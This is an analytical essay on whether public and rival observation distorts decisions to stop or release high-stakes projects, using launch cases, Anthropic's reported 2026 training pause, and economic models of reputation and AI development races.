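# Does public visibility distort safety decisions to stop or release high-stakes projects?

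## What counts as a distorted stop or release decision

People who run dangerous projects, such as rocket launches, drug trials, nuclear programmes and the training of advanced AI models, have to decide whether to continue when someone raises a safety concern. The press, their investors and their competitors are often watching. Economists, psychologists and accident researchers have asked whether being watched changes the decision, and have proposed mechanisms by which it could make the decision better or worse.

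On 27 May 2020, SpaceX controllers called off a launch attempt because of the weather, seventeen minutes before liftoff. It would have been the first crewed launch to orbit from the United States in nearly nine years. SpaceNews reported that President Trump and Vice President Pence had come to Florida to watch, and that Trump left without giving his planned speech. According to NASA (2020), rain, cloud, lightning and electric-field readings had all violated the preset launch criteria at some point that day. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, recalled people asking whether he would feel pressure with so many important guests, and answered that NASA does not launch if it is not ready.

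The case does not establish whether the audience influenced the decision. The weather rules left the controllers little discretion, the next attempt was only three days away, and a lightning strike on a crewed rocket would have happened in front of the same guests. The president's attendance may have made the team keener to launch or more afraid of failing, but with a storm that close they would probably have stopped either way.

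A **stop decision** is a choice, made after someone raises a safety concern, to continue a project or to pause, abort or cancel it. A **release decision** is a choice to launch, approve or deploy something, or to hold it back. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time), made both kinds of decision in late 2026. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes.

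Some stops are automatic and involve no decision that an audience could influence. During a practice countdown in February 2026 for Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, an automatic sequencer halted the clock about five minutes before zero because a hydrogen leak had spiked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Will Wait Until March for Artemis II* (2026). NASA's managers made their decision afterwards, when they gave up the February launch window and aimed for March.

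People can get these decisions wrong by going ahead when they should stop, or by stopping when they should go ahead. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) built both errors into a theory of organisational reliability and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Guarding against one error tends to produce more of the other. For example, suppose two independent reviewers each pass 10% of unsafe launches and block 10% of safe ones. If either can veto a launch, together they pass only 1% of unsafe launches but block 19% of safe ones.

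Whether a decision was an error depends on what people knew when they made it. If a 5% chance of killing the crew was too high, launching was a mistake even if the crew survived. Outsiders mostly see results, so they notice a reckless launch when it fails but seldom recognise one that succeeds. A needless stop usually leaves no proof that it was needless.

### Who watches, and what they see

**Visibility** is the extent to which outsiders can see a decision, its reasons or its outcome while the decision-makers still have something to lose. Public observation means visibility to the press, voters, customers or investors, and rival observation means visibility to competitors, who may change their own plans in response. Regulators fit neither group well because they can often demand the evidence and order a halt, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their watching from the effect of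 their power.

The same decision can reach these audiences at different times and in different words. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market listing filing that it had delayed training for more than a month to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that the company also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Five weeks later, when the shares were already trading, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay to the public in an essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay that presents the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety and denies that any incident prompted it.

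So outsiders learned of the decision and the stated reasons but could verify very little. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough for training to begin. The outcome is even harder to verify, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay.

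In theory, whether an audience sees a decision itself or only its consequences matters a good deal. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert who wants to look able to her employer. If her employer sees her action, not just its consequences, she has a reason to ignore useful private information and do what people expect of an able expert. Her employer then gets worse decisions and finds it harder to tell whether she is able. An engineer would be in the same position if she privately doubted a part at a company where everyone expects competent people to launch, or had private grounds for confidence at one where everyone expects them to wait.

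### The unobserved benchmark

**Distortion** is the difference between the decision people make when observed and the decision they would make unobserved, with the same information and the same risk to others. The unobserved decision might be wrong, so a distortion can be an improvement.

Visibility can change what decision-makers know. Openness may bring in outside experts who spot a fault, or it may lead staff to stop writing down their worries. These are real effects of visibility, but the definition's condition about information excludes them to isolate how being watched affects people who have the same facts.

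Nobody can make the same decision twice, once in public and once in private. Experimenters can approximate this comparison by randomly assigning people to decide in public or in private, usually with small stakes. Researchers using historical records have to find public and private decisions that were otherwise alike.

### A worked example

Let success be worth B, let failure cost L, and let stopping be worth 0. If p is the chance of failure, going ahead is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. That is better than stopping as long as

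p < B / (B + L).

With B = 10 and L = 990, the limit is 10/1,000, or 1%. A team should go ahead if it estimates the risk at 0.5% and stop if it estimates the risk at 3%.

Now let people watch. Suppose they think less of a team that stops, so that stopping costs the decision-makers a **stopping penalty** R in reputation, money or position. They may also pile extra blame on a team whose project fails, which adds a **failure penalty** K to the loss. The limit becomes

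p < (B + R) / (B + L + K).

| What observers add | Calculation | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Stopping penalty of 10 | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Failure penalty of 1,000 | 10 / 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Both penalties | 20 / 2,000 | 1% |
| Reward of 5 for stopping | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% |

An audience can thus make the same team bolder, more timid or neither, depending on which penalty it raises more after weighting each by how often it applies. In the example, it takes a failure penalty of 1,000 to offset a stopping penalty of 10, because the team incurs the stopping penalty every time it stops but the failure penalty only when the project fails. In general, the two cancel when the failure penalty K equals the stopping penalty R divided by the original limit on acceptable risk. If that limit were one in a thousand, K would have to be a thousand times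 R.

A manager can lose her job only once, however large the harm, and some of the blame falls on other people. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even a competitor's, could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives some reason to expect that, for rare and very large harms, the fear of being seen to stop will outweigh the fear of blame, provided that observers do punish stopping.

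They may not. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is weak evidence of a reward for stopping, because the filing had disclosed the delay before the shares traded and, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a reward from recruits. He asks those who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in that account, but if he is right, R can be negative for some developers, and observers would then push them towards needless stops.

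An audience changes the decision only when the risk lies between the limit the team would use in private and the one it uses when watched. With only the stopping penalty of 10, an audience turns a stop into a launch at a 1.5% chance of failure, but the team would launch at 0.2% and stop at 10% either way. Only close calls can reveal a distortion, so we can learn little about the influence of SpaceX's guests from its decision to stop in bad weather. Observers can also change the team's estimate of p without changing its limit. A team that dreads an embarrassing stop may convince itself that a 2% risk is a 0.5% risk, and an outsider couldn't tell this from a change in the limit.

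The same formula also covers welcome distortions. Suppose the people at risk are strangers and the team, left to itself, counts only 490 of the 990 in harm. It will accept a 2% chance of failure. A failure penalty of 500 lowers the limit to 10/1,000, or 1%, which is the limit the team would have used if it had counted all the harm.

Wanting to be proved right can also distort a decision. Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* studies an expert whose employer will learn the consequences of her action, which makes her more likely to choose the action that is probably right. This can leave the employer worse off when one error does far more harm than the other. With the numbers above, an expert who cared only about being proved right would launch at any risk below 50%, fifty times the proper limit.

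### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Highly visible projects are usually larger than other projects, more money has been spent on them, and they tend to have deadlines. The 2020 SpaceX launch had an instantaneous launch window, so any delay meant a postponement, and the space station's orbit limited the days on which the team could try again. If highly visible projects continue more often after bad news, these differences may be the reason, rather than visibility.

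Psychologists use the term **escalation of commitment** for putting more into a course of action after bad news about it than its prospects justify. Meyer (2013), in *The psychology of project termination*, counted 34 suggested causes in research published since 1978, some social and many not. He then asked 482 people, most with project experience, whether they would continue a late, over-budget $25 million project that they had recommended, and 64% said yes. His scenario included a review meeting but no press, voters or rival, so a majority can choose to continue without any outside audience.

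Continuing the project was less clearly a mistake than Meyer supposes. He treats the project as plainly failing, and it does lose money over its whole life, since a promised 30% return on $25 million implies income of $32.5 million and the expected total cost had risen to $33.5 million. But the money already spent is gone whether or not the company finishes. In the latest of his five versions, the company has spent $27.5 million. Finishing takes another $6 million and gives up $14 million in salvage, but brings in $32.5 million, so finishing is better than stopping by $12.5 million. In the earliest version the margin is only $1.5 million, and the money could well earn more elsewhere. A researcher who counted all these continuations as escalation, and then found more of them on watched projects because those projects were further along, would wrongly blame the audience for financially sound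 decisions.

Another problem is **selection on the outcome**, because investigators study disasters and not quiet successes. Everyone who studies the subject knows about Challenger. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that the shuttle was lost in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather threatened the rubber seals in its boosters. Suppose managers override 1,000 such warnings and 2% of the flights fail. Investigators examine the 20 failures and find outside pressure in nearly all of them. They learn little from this until somebody looks for the same pressure in the 980 flights that returned safely and in the launches that managers called off.

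Called-off launches and releases get a news story and then tend to get little attention afterward. DW (2026) reported that NASA postponed Artemis II several times after moving the rocket to its pad in January 2026, and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model that September. Private stops are harder to find, because a team that quietly abandons a project nobody knew about may leave no public record. The comparison would need those decisions most.

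Visibility is also easy to confuse with pressures that would exist without it. The space station's orbit sets a launch date whether or not anyone is watching, but if a chief executive has announced the date on television, missing it is also embarrassing. Money already spent can influence a manager's decision in private, and more so if she must justify it to shareholders. A developer that pauses for six weeks loses six weeks to its rivals even if they never hear of the pause, so most of the lost ground that Anthropic described to investors is not a stopping penalty in the sense defined above. Observation by rivals adds only the effects of their knowing about the pause, for instance if they speed up to exploit the gap or slow down as well.

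If stopping in the example would set the team back by 10 against its competitors, whether or not anyone is watching, the private limit is 20/1,000, or 2%. A penalty of 10 from onlookers for stopping raises it to 3%. Comparing that 3% with the 1% limit of a team without competitors would attribute two percentage points to the audience, when one of them comes from competition.

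## Models of decision-makers who care about their reputation

The stopping penalty in the worked example was an assumption, but economists have built models in which such a penalty follows from what outsiders can see.

Suppose outsiders cannot tell how good a project is. A manager with a weak project has less to gain from persisting, so she gives up sooner than a manager with a strong one. Outsiders know this, so they take an early stop as a sign of a weak project and probably a weak manager. A manager who expects that judgement has a reason to delay stopping, even when she privately thinks the project should end. This incentive can arise even if everyone is rational and nobody dislikes caution.

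### How the delay arises

Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev (2013), in *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, model managers who each run one project, such as a start-up or a research programme. Nobody knows whether a given project can succeed. One that can will pay off at a random time, so everyone grows more pessimistic the longer a project goes without a payoff. Only the manager knows how large the payoff would be, and its size represents her ability in the model. Success reveals the size to everyone. If she stops before then, outsiders have to infer it from how long she continued.

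If outsiders could see the size of the payoff, she would stop when

λθp = c + rγθ.

Here θ is the payoff, p is the current chance that the project can succeed, λ is the yearly rate at which a project that can succeed pays off, c is the yearly running cost, r is the discount rate and γ is the value of reputation per unit of perceived quality. The left side is the expected gain from waiting a little longer. The right side is the loss from waiting, which includes the delay in collecting the reputational reward.

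The illustrative table below uses the paper's parameters (λ = 0.2, c = 0.05, r = 0.05, γ = 0.5 and a 50% initial chance of success) but only two kinds of manager, whereas the paper has a continuous range.

| | Weak project | Strong project |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it succeeds | 1 | 2 |
| Value of the manager's reputation if outsiders know the quality | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Stopping time if outsiders can see the quality | 2.6 years | 5.5 years |
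| Stopping time if they cannot | 2.6 years | 12.8 years |
| Chance, at that last time, that the project can still succeed | 38% | 7% |

Suppose outsiders expected weak projects to stop at 2.6 years and strong ones at 5.5. The manager of a weak project would get a payoff of 0.5 by stopping at 2.6 years, but about 0.83 on average, after running costs, by continuing to 5.5 years and passing for strong. She would therefore continue, and outsiders would soon learn to distrust a stop at 5.5 years. The manager of a strong project can set herself apart only by continuing for so long that the weak project's manager would not gain from copying her, which takes 12.8 years with these numbers.

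So the manager of the weak project stops on time, and only the manager of the strong one delays. Across the paper's full range of managers, the worst projects likewise stop when they should, while the best run about 160% longer than they would if outsiders could see their quality.

### Stopping together

Grenadier and colleagues then add an industry-wide shock. Everyone sees the shock, which forces some projects to stop regardless of their quality, but only the manager knows whether hers is one of them. Their example is solar energy, where the price of polysilicon fell from $475 a kilogram in 2008 to under $40 in 2011. The fall ruined many firms, including good ones, that had bet on other materials, and outsiders could not easily tell which closures it had caused.

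When a shock forces some projects to end, stopping another one reveals little about its manager, so she can stop with less harm to her reputation. Imagine 100 projects ranked by quality from 0 to 100, and a shock that forces one of them, picked at random, to end. If the nine weakest end too, outsiders see ten stops and cannot tell them apart. The nine have an average rank of about 4.5 and the one forced to end has an expected rank of about 55, so the ten together average between 9 and 10. Managers whose projects rank below that level gain by stopping too. A manager whose project ranks at 20 would look worse than she is if she stopped, so she carries on. In the paper's calculations, a shock that hits 1% of projects therefore ends 10% of them, and one that hits 5% ends about 4.5 times as many as it hits.

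Managers who know that a shock may come wait longer before stopping a project. Those with weak projects hope to blame the shock for their failure, and those with strong projects hold out even longer to avoid being mistaken for them. When the possible shock would hit 1% of projects, the prospect of it delays stopping by a further 20% to 40% of the ideal running time, on top of the delay already described. The paper uses the term "living dead" for the growing number of projects that would have ended long ago if outsiders could see their quality. With the paper's parameters, there are none for the first two and a half years, but after five and a half years every surviving project is one. When the shock comes, outsiders see a much larger collapse than the shock alone would cause.

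The average manager is still better off with some risk of a shock than with none, because a shock ends projects that would otherwise drag on. Only managers with the very best projects would prefer never to face one.

If safety decisions work this way, stops should cluster after a public accident or a new regulation, and many of the people who stop will have already had doubts for some time. A researcher who attributed all of those stops to the accident would overstate how much people learned from it. To separate the effect of learning from that of concern for reputation, Grenadier and colleagues suggest comparing how managers with more and less reputation at stake respond to the same shock. They cite a layoff study by Agarwal and Kolev, which found that chief executives with four years or less in the job were more likely to cut staff during recession months. That fits the model, but new chief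 executives differ from old ones in other ways, and boards sometimes hire them to cut costs.

### Bad news that comes too late

Managers in that model know from the start how good their projects are. In *Experimenting with Career Concerns* (Halac and Kremer, 2018), the manager initially knows no more than anyone else and learns in private. Outsiders see only whether he continues. In the version closest to safety, a bad project occasionally produces failures that only he observes, like near misses that a company never reports. The right policy is to quit at the first failure, but he does so only if it comes before a certain date. If it comes later, he continues with a project he knows is bad.

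The date exists because the manager's reputation grows for as long as he continues. Outsiders reason that a bad project would probably have hit trouble by now, so the longer he continues, the more he has to lose by quitting.

Suppose, for illustration, that a bad project fails once a year on average and loses its manager 0.8 a year, while a spotless reputation is worth 1 a year. He will then quit on bad news only while outsiders see less than an 80% chance that the project is good. If they start at 50%, they reach 80% after about 17 months without a failure. A quarter of bad projects last that long, and he will keep these, which make up 12.5% of all projects. If outsiders start at 70%, they reach 80% after six and a half months. Fewer projects are bad to begin with, but 58% of the bad ones last that long without failing, so the known-bad projects he keeps rise to 17.5% of the total.

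Initial trust therefore makes the problem worse, and Halac and Kremer prove a general version of this result. They also find that publishing a rough assessment of the project at the outset can be harmful. A favourable assessment brings the date forward and an unfavourable one pushes it back, and the first effect is larger because early losses weigh more than late ones. A perfect assessment would remove the problem. When managers learn from good news, such as a breakthrough, they still continue too long, but publishing an assessment always helps.

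Asking for more precise progress reports may not help either. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor who can end a project and a manager who can secretly inflate its results at some cost. As the reports become more precise, the manager of a bad project has to inflate them more to avoid discovery. If the investor can act quickly and the reports are precise enough, she learns almost nothing from them. The manager inflates results most when the investor is about to end the project, so impressive results often come just before the end.

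### Seeing the decision or seeing the outcome

A numerical example from Prat, retold here with launch inspectors, illustrates his distinction between seeing what an expert does and seeing how it turns out. Half of all launches are safe and half of all inspectors are able. An able inspector always recognises a safe launch but can only guess about an unsafe one. The others always guess. No inspector knows whether she is able.

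An inspector whose employer learns only whether she was right does best to follow her own judgement, and she is right five times out of eight. If the employer also sees her verdict, objecting to a safe launch reveals that she is less able, because an able inspector never makes that mistake. Approving an unsafe launch does not hurt her reputation, because able inspectors do that as often as less able ones. She therefore approves every launch and is right half the time, and her employer learns nothing about her ability.

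The bias depends entirely on whether able inspectors are better at recognising safe launches or unsafe ones. If they always recognised an unsafe launch but guessed about safe ones, every inspector would object every time.

Prat concludes that employers should sometimes commit to judging experts by results alone, without looking at their decisions. This is hard to apply to decisions to stop a project. In his model, the employer learns whether the expert was right whatever she decided, but a cancelled launch usually leaves no result to judge.

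Making more outcomes visible can also make people bolder. In *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, a working paper about research projects, Lukyanov (2025) asks when concern for reputation leads experts to play safe. An expert chooses between a safe project and a risky one whose outcome gives evidence of her ability. If the safe project reveals nothing about her, and successes and failures are equally visible, concern for reputation does not by itself make her cautious.

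Nobody can expect a fair test to lower their reputation on average. Suppose observers think an expert has a 50% chance of being able. Able experts succeed 80% of the time and less able ones 40%. She has a 60% chance of success, which would raise her reputation to 67%, and a 40% chance of failure, which would lower it to 25%. Weighted by these chances, the average is 50%, where she began. The test matters to her only if she values equal gains and losses in reputation differently. If she would lose her job after a fall from 50% but gain only a little prestige from a rise, she will avoid the test.

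In Lukyanov's model, making failures more visible also makes experts with high reputations less cautious. His example is journals that agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result, so that a failed experiment still counts as work done. He proposes ways to test this but does not test it.

The result depends on the model's assumption that an expert gets nothing from an outcome that goes unrecorded, which fits research much better than safety. Under this assumption, a visible failure that leaves her reputation at 25% is better for her than an invisible one. That may be true of a scientist with a shelved experiment. But a company that hides a failed safety test normally keeps the reputation it had, so exposure would lower it from 50% to 25%. If the model is changed to reflect this, making failures more visible encourages caution.

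### Precautions that leave no proof

If the acceptable risk of failure is 1%, a team is right to stop a project with a 5% risk. But 95 out of 100 such projects would have gone well, so even if outsiders could see how each cancelled project would have turned out, most of the stops would look unnecessary.

*Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) examines a related difficulty for people who give warnings. A technical adviser warns a team that a task will be hard. The team can use its standard method, which fails if she is right, or a more expensive one that works either way. Failure of the standard method loses the project but shows that she was right, while success with the expensive method leaves nobody knowing whether the extra expense was necessary. The more the team trusts her, the more likely it is to choose the expensive method, so people learn less about whether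 she deserves that trust.

An adviser may come to prefer having her judgement rarely tested. In Lashkery and Lukyanov's numerical example, others initially give her a 31% chance of being a good judge, and one confirmed warning raises it to 36%. She then blocks the next project, although it would have been worth doing. While no project is running, the team's practical experience of the standard method lapses, and the following team finds the expensive method more attractive. From then on, only outside reviews test her, on average once every 100 projects. A poor judge can expect this protection to last for 500 projects. Lashkery and Lukyanov present the example as proof that such behaviour is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens. The example requires that the adviser can block a project outright and that she cares more about losing reputation than about gaining the same amount.

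Without proof of what would have happened, a team that stops a project for a good reason gets little credit. Someone who habitually exaggerates danger is also hard to catch, as long as people keep doing what she says.

A stop can also hide a bad decision to start. *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011) models an expert who recommends a reform that her employer may cancel if bad news arrives. After a cancellation, nobody can find out whether the reform would have worked. This makes less well informed experts more willing to recommend it, since there is a fair chance that no one will ever see it fail. By the same logic, a company might begin a dangerous project more readily if it knew it could later pause without anyone learning how badly things would have gone.

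*Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) shows that an adviser may also stop giving advice if her clients put more effort into carrying it out, because a failure then reflects more clearly on her.

### Whether the assumptions fit safety decisions

In the model of Grenadier and colleagues, a hopeless project wastes its manager's money but hurts nobody else. Suppose that running the strong project in the illustration also does expected harm to strangers worth 0.02 a year. A manager who had to pay for that harm would stop after 4.2 years. A manager who ignored it would stop after 5.5 years if outsiders could see the project's quality, and after 12.8 years if they could see only her actions. Her concern for appearances would therefore expose strangers to the risk for another 7.3 years, on top of the 1.3 years added by ignoring the harm.

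The model also leaves out accidents, so a bad project never pays off but never causes a public disaster either. Fear of such a disaster would shorten the delay in stopping, though perhaps not by much when the disaster is unlikely. If the manager has a 1% chance each year of losing a reputation worth 1.0, her expected loss is 0.01 a year, a fifth of what she already spends on running the project. At a 10% chance, the expected loss would be twice her running costs, and she might well stop too early.

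They also assume that an early stop is a bad sign, which is doubtful when the reason for stopping is a fault that somebody had to find. Chen, Ishida and Suen (2020), in *Reputation Concerns in Risky Experimentation*, point out that able people succeed sooner but also discover sooner that a project is unpromising. Able and weak managers may then both stop early, so an early stop carries much less stigma, although weak managers may still delay for a while to stop when able ones do. An early stop would also carry much less stigma for a company with a good safety team if outsiders understood that good teams find more problems.

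Unlike the managers in these models, companies can say why they are stopping. If outsiders believe that the reason is safety, they learn little about the quality of the product from the stop. But a company can also use safety as an excuse to stop a product that was going to disappoint. The excuse would then work like the industry-wide shock, because some strong projects really do stop for safety and outsiders can't easily tell the weak ones apart from them. This would make stopping easier for everyone, but it would also make outsiders suspicious of the stated reason.

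How much people know about their own ability also matters. Chen (2015), in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, recalls Bengt Holmström's earlier result that people unsure of their ability take too few risks, even when a gain in reputation is worth the same to them at every level. This conflicts with Lukyanov's neutral case, so Lukyanov's result must depend on details of his set-up. Chen shows that people who privately know their ability always take too many risks. The developers of a dangerous technology usually know more than the public about how good they are at it, which puts them nearer to Chen's case.

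The assumption that fits worst, shared by all of these models, is that outsiders are trying to judge ability. In none of them do outsiders try to judge whether the manager cares about the people she puts at risk, which is what voters, and some recruits, may most want to know about a company with a dangerous product. To that audience, stopping at a loss is a good sign, because a careless manager would be less willing to accept the loss. The reasoning that kept the strong project running for 12.8 years would then work in reverse. If careless companies are willing to pause briefly for show, a careful one has to stop for longer than safety requires to distinguish itself.

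## Models of rivals who watch each other

In the models discussed so far, outsiders only form an opinion of a manager. But a competitor that sees a company stop can speed up, carry on or stop too, and the company will consider this before deciding. Models of races to build a dangerous technology have different implications for whether rivals should know more or less about each other, largely because they differ in what rivals can see.

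### Seeing how close the race is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works, and if the AI fails, the disaster ruins every team. A team gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between them, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

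With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability, up to the maximum of 1. It therefore takes risks only when its capability is below 2, and a team taking risks wins only when both teams' capabilities are below 2, which happens in a quarter of races. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can set its safety no higher than its lead, or a reckless rival would overtake it. The lead is too small for complete safety in 44% of races.

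The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 4 | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 23% | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". They also point out an exception, shown in the last column. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

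The curse also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, team 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where k is a team's capability minus its safety and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With the parameters they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that value, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65% of the time. When luck matters more than this, cutting safety gains a team little, so even close rivals are careful. Teams that can see they are far behind also have less reason to gamble.

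Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without proving it, the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country hurried to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the Americans knew that they had 40 and the Soviet Union only 4, but by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Most of the build-up therefore came after they had learned the truth, which fits the model badly. The example also concerns the number of missiles more than how carefully either side built them.

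In both models, the teams choose their safety levels once and at the same time, so a team cannot show its rival that it is being more careful and get some restraint in return. The models therefore leave out the main way a visible stop might help.

### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. Each firm advances its technology at the same steady speed until it stops, and it can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep their profits.

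A firm that continues a moment longer raises all its later profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. Continuing benefits the firm as long as the proportional growth rate of profits exceeds the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The technology then has a ceiling, the point at which a firm level with its rival would no longer want to continue even if the rival stopped there. If one firm stops at the ceiling, the other sees this and stops too, so either firm can end the race and neither gains by going on. If a firm stops below the ceiling, its rival may pull ahead.

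The last firm to stop also goes at least as far as a monopolist would. Fudenberg and Koh model the monopolist as a firm whose rival never started, and they assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from advancing. The last firm therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

One of their examples is a contest for market share. A firm at technology level x competes for a prize that grows as exp(βx), and its share of the prize is exp(γx) divided by the sum of that expression for both firms. The larger γ is, the more a small lead is worth. The hazard rate starts at λ₀ and grows as exp(κt). When the firms are level, advancing raises profits at the rate β + γ/2, which gives

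ceiling = (1/κ) log((β + γ/2) / λ₀).

The monopolist's profits grow at the rate β + γ/(exp(γt) + 1), and the floor is where this rate equals the hazard. With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4, λ₀ = 0.2 and γ = 1:

| Stopping point | Technology level | Hazard rate there | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where both firms would like to stop together | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
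| Ceiling | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

The first row and the last column follow from the same formulas. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, the firms stop together at the ceiling. Both would have preferred to stop at 1.0, but if one stopped there, the other would carry on because it could still raise its profits at a rate of 0.80 against a hazard of 0.30. If γ = 0, a lead gains no market share and the floor and the ceiling are both 1.0, so neither firm continues past that point. Perfect observation therefore limits the race, but with γ = 1 the limit is far beyond what either firm wants. The 22% is also based on firms that count only their own profits.

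### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is high enough that each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did too. Advancing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25. The hazard rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times a firm's current annual profits, while stopping together now is worth 10 times those profits.

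A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the disaster may come before then. If the rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice, stopping first is worse than racing forever, so there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the average delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. The threshold is so long because racing is nearly worthless here. With an average delay of 15 years, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing before the disaster, yet stopping first is still as good as racing forever.

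Even when news travels fast, each firm would rather stop second, because it gains a small lead before it learns that its rival has stopped. If the news takes about five weeks on average, stopping second is worth 9.5 and stopping first 8.9. If both firms put off stopping for about a month, each loses as much as it would gain by stopping second, so long stand-offs are unlikely. Fudenberg and Koh prove, under conditions that this example meets, that as the news delay gets shorter, the expected distance beyond the ceiling shrinks at least roughly in proportion.

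### Doubts about the rival

The firms may also suspect each other of being reckless. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm either is rational or never stops, and that neither knows which kind the other is. When news that a firm has stopped travels faster, stopping first is less risky because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which undermines any plan to stop together.

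In the table below, each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The other parameters are the same as before, and the payoffs are again multiples of current annual profits.

| Average delay | Stop at once, expecting a rational rival to do the same | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first, with a rational rival following later | Race forever against a rival that also races |
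|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes an average of 2.5 years to arrive, two rational firms can both stop at once, because waiting for proof is slightly worse. They may also both race forever, because neither would stop first. If the delay is one year, each firm would rather wait for proof, but stopping first is still worse than racing, so neither ever stops. If the delay is six months, stopping first is worthwhile, so one firm can stop and a rational rival will follow. Early stopping is impossible when the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years.

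With these parameters, this reversal happens only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at between about 7% and 12%. At higher levels of trust, firms become willing to stop first before news is fast enough to ruin the plan to stop together. The recovery is weak. For a delay of six months, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that two rational firms have at most a 90% chance of racing forever. Instant news lowers this limit to 30%. The example shows that more transparency can make matters worse, but it gives little reason to expect this in practice.

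### Capability as evidence of a stop

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns its rival is close has more reason to cut corners. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that learns its rival has stopped has less to fear from stopping too, and it still has time to respond. This difference in what competitors learn about each other explains most of the disagreement between the two papers. The penalty for stopping visibly falls if the rival also stops and rises if the rival speeds up.

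A firm can also use information about a rival's capability to tell whether the rival has kept to a slower pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's follow-up, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm can pause and resume whenever it likes, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm at full speed. The hazard is zero while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, the hazard is positive and may grow with the gap. A firm's profits again rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a rate β with its rival's.

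Suppose the hazard is constant above the safe level. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start together at the safe level can't keep to a safe pace, because each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to that pace, and both always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, the firms may either keep to the safe pace or race. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

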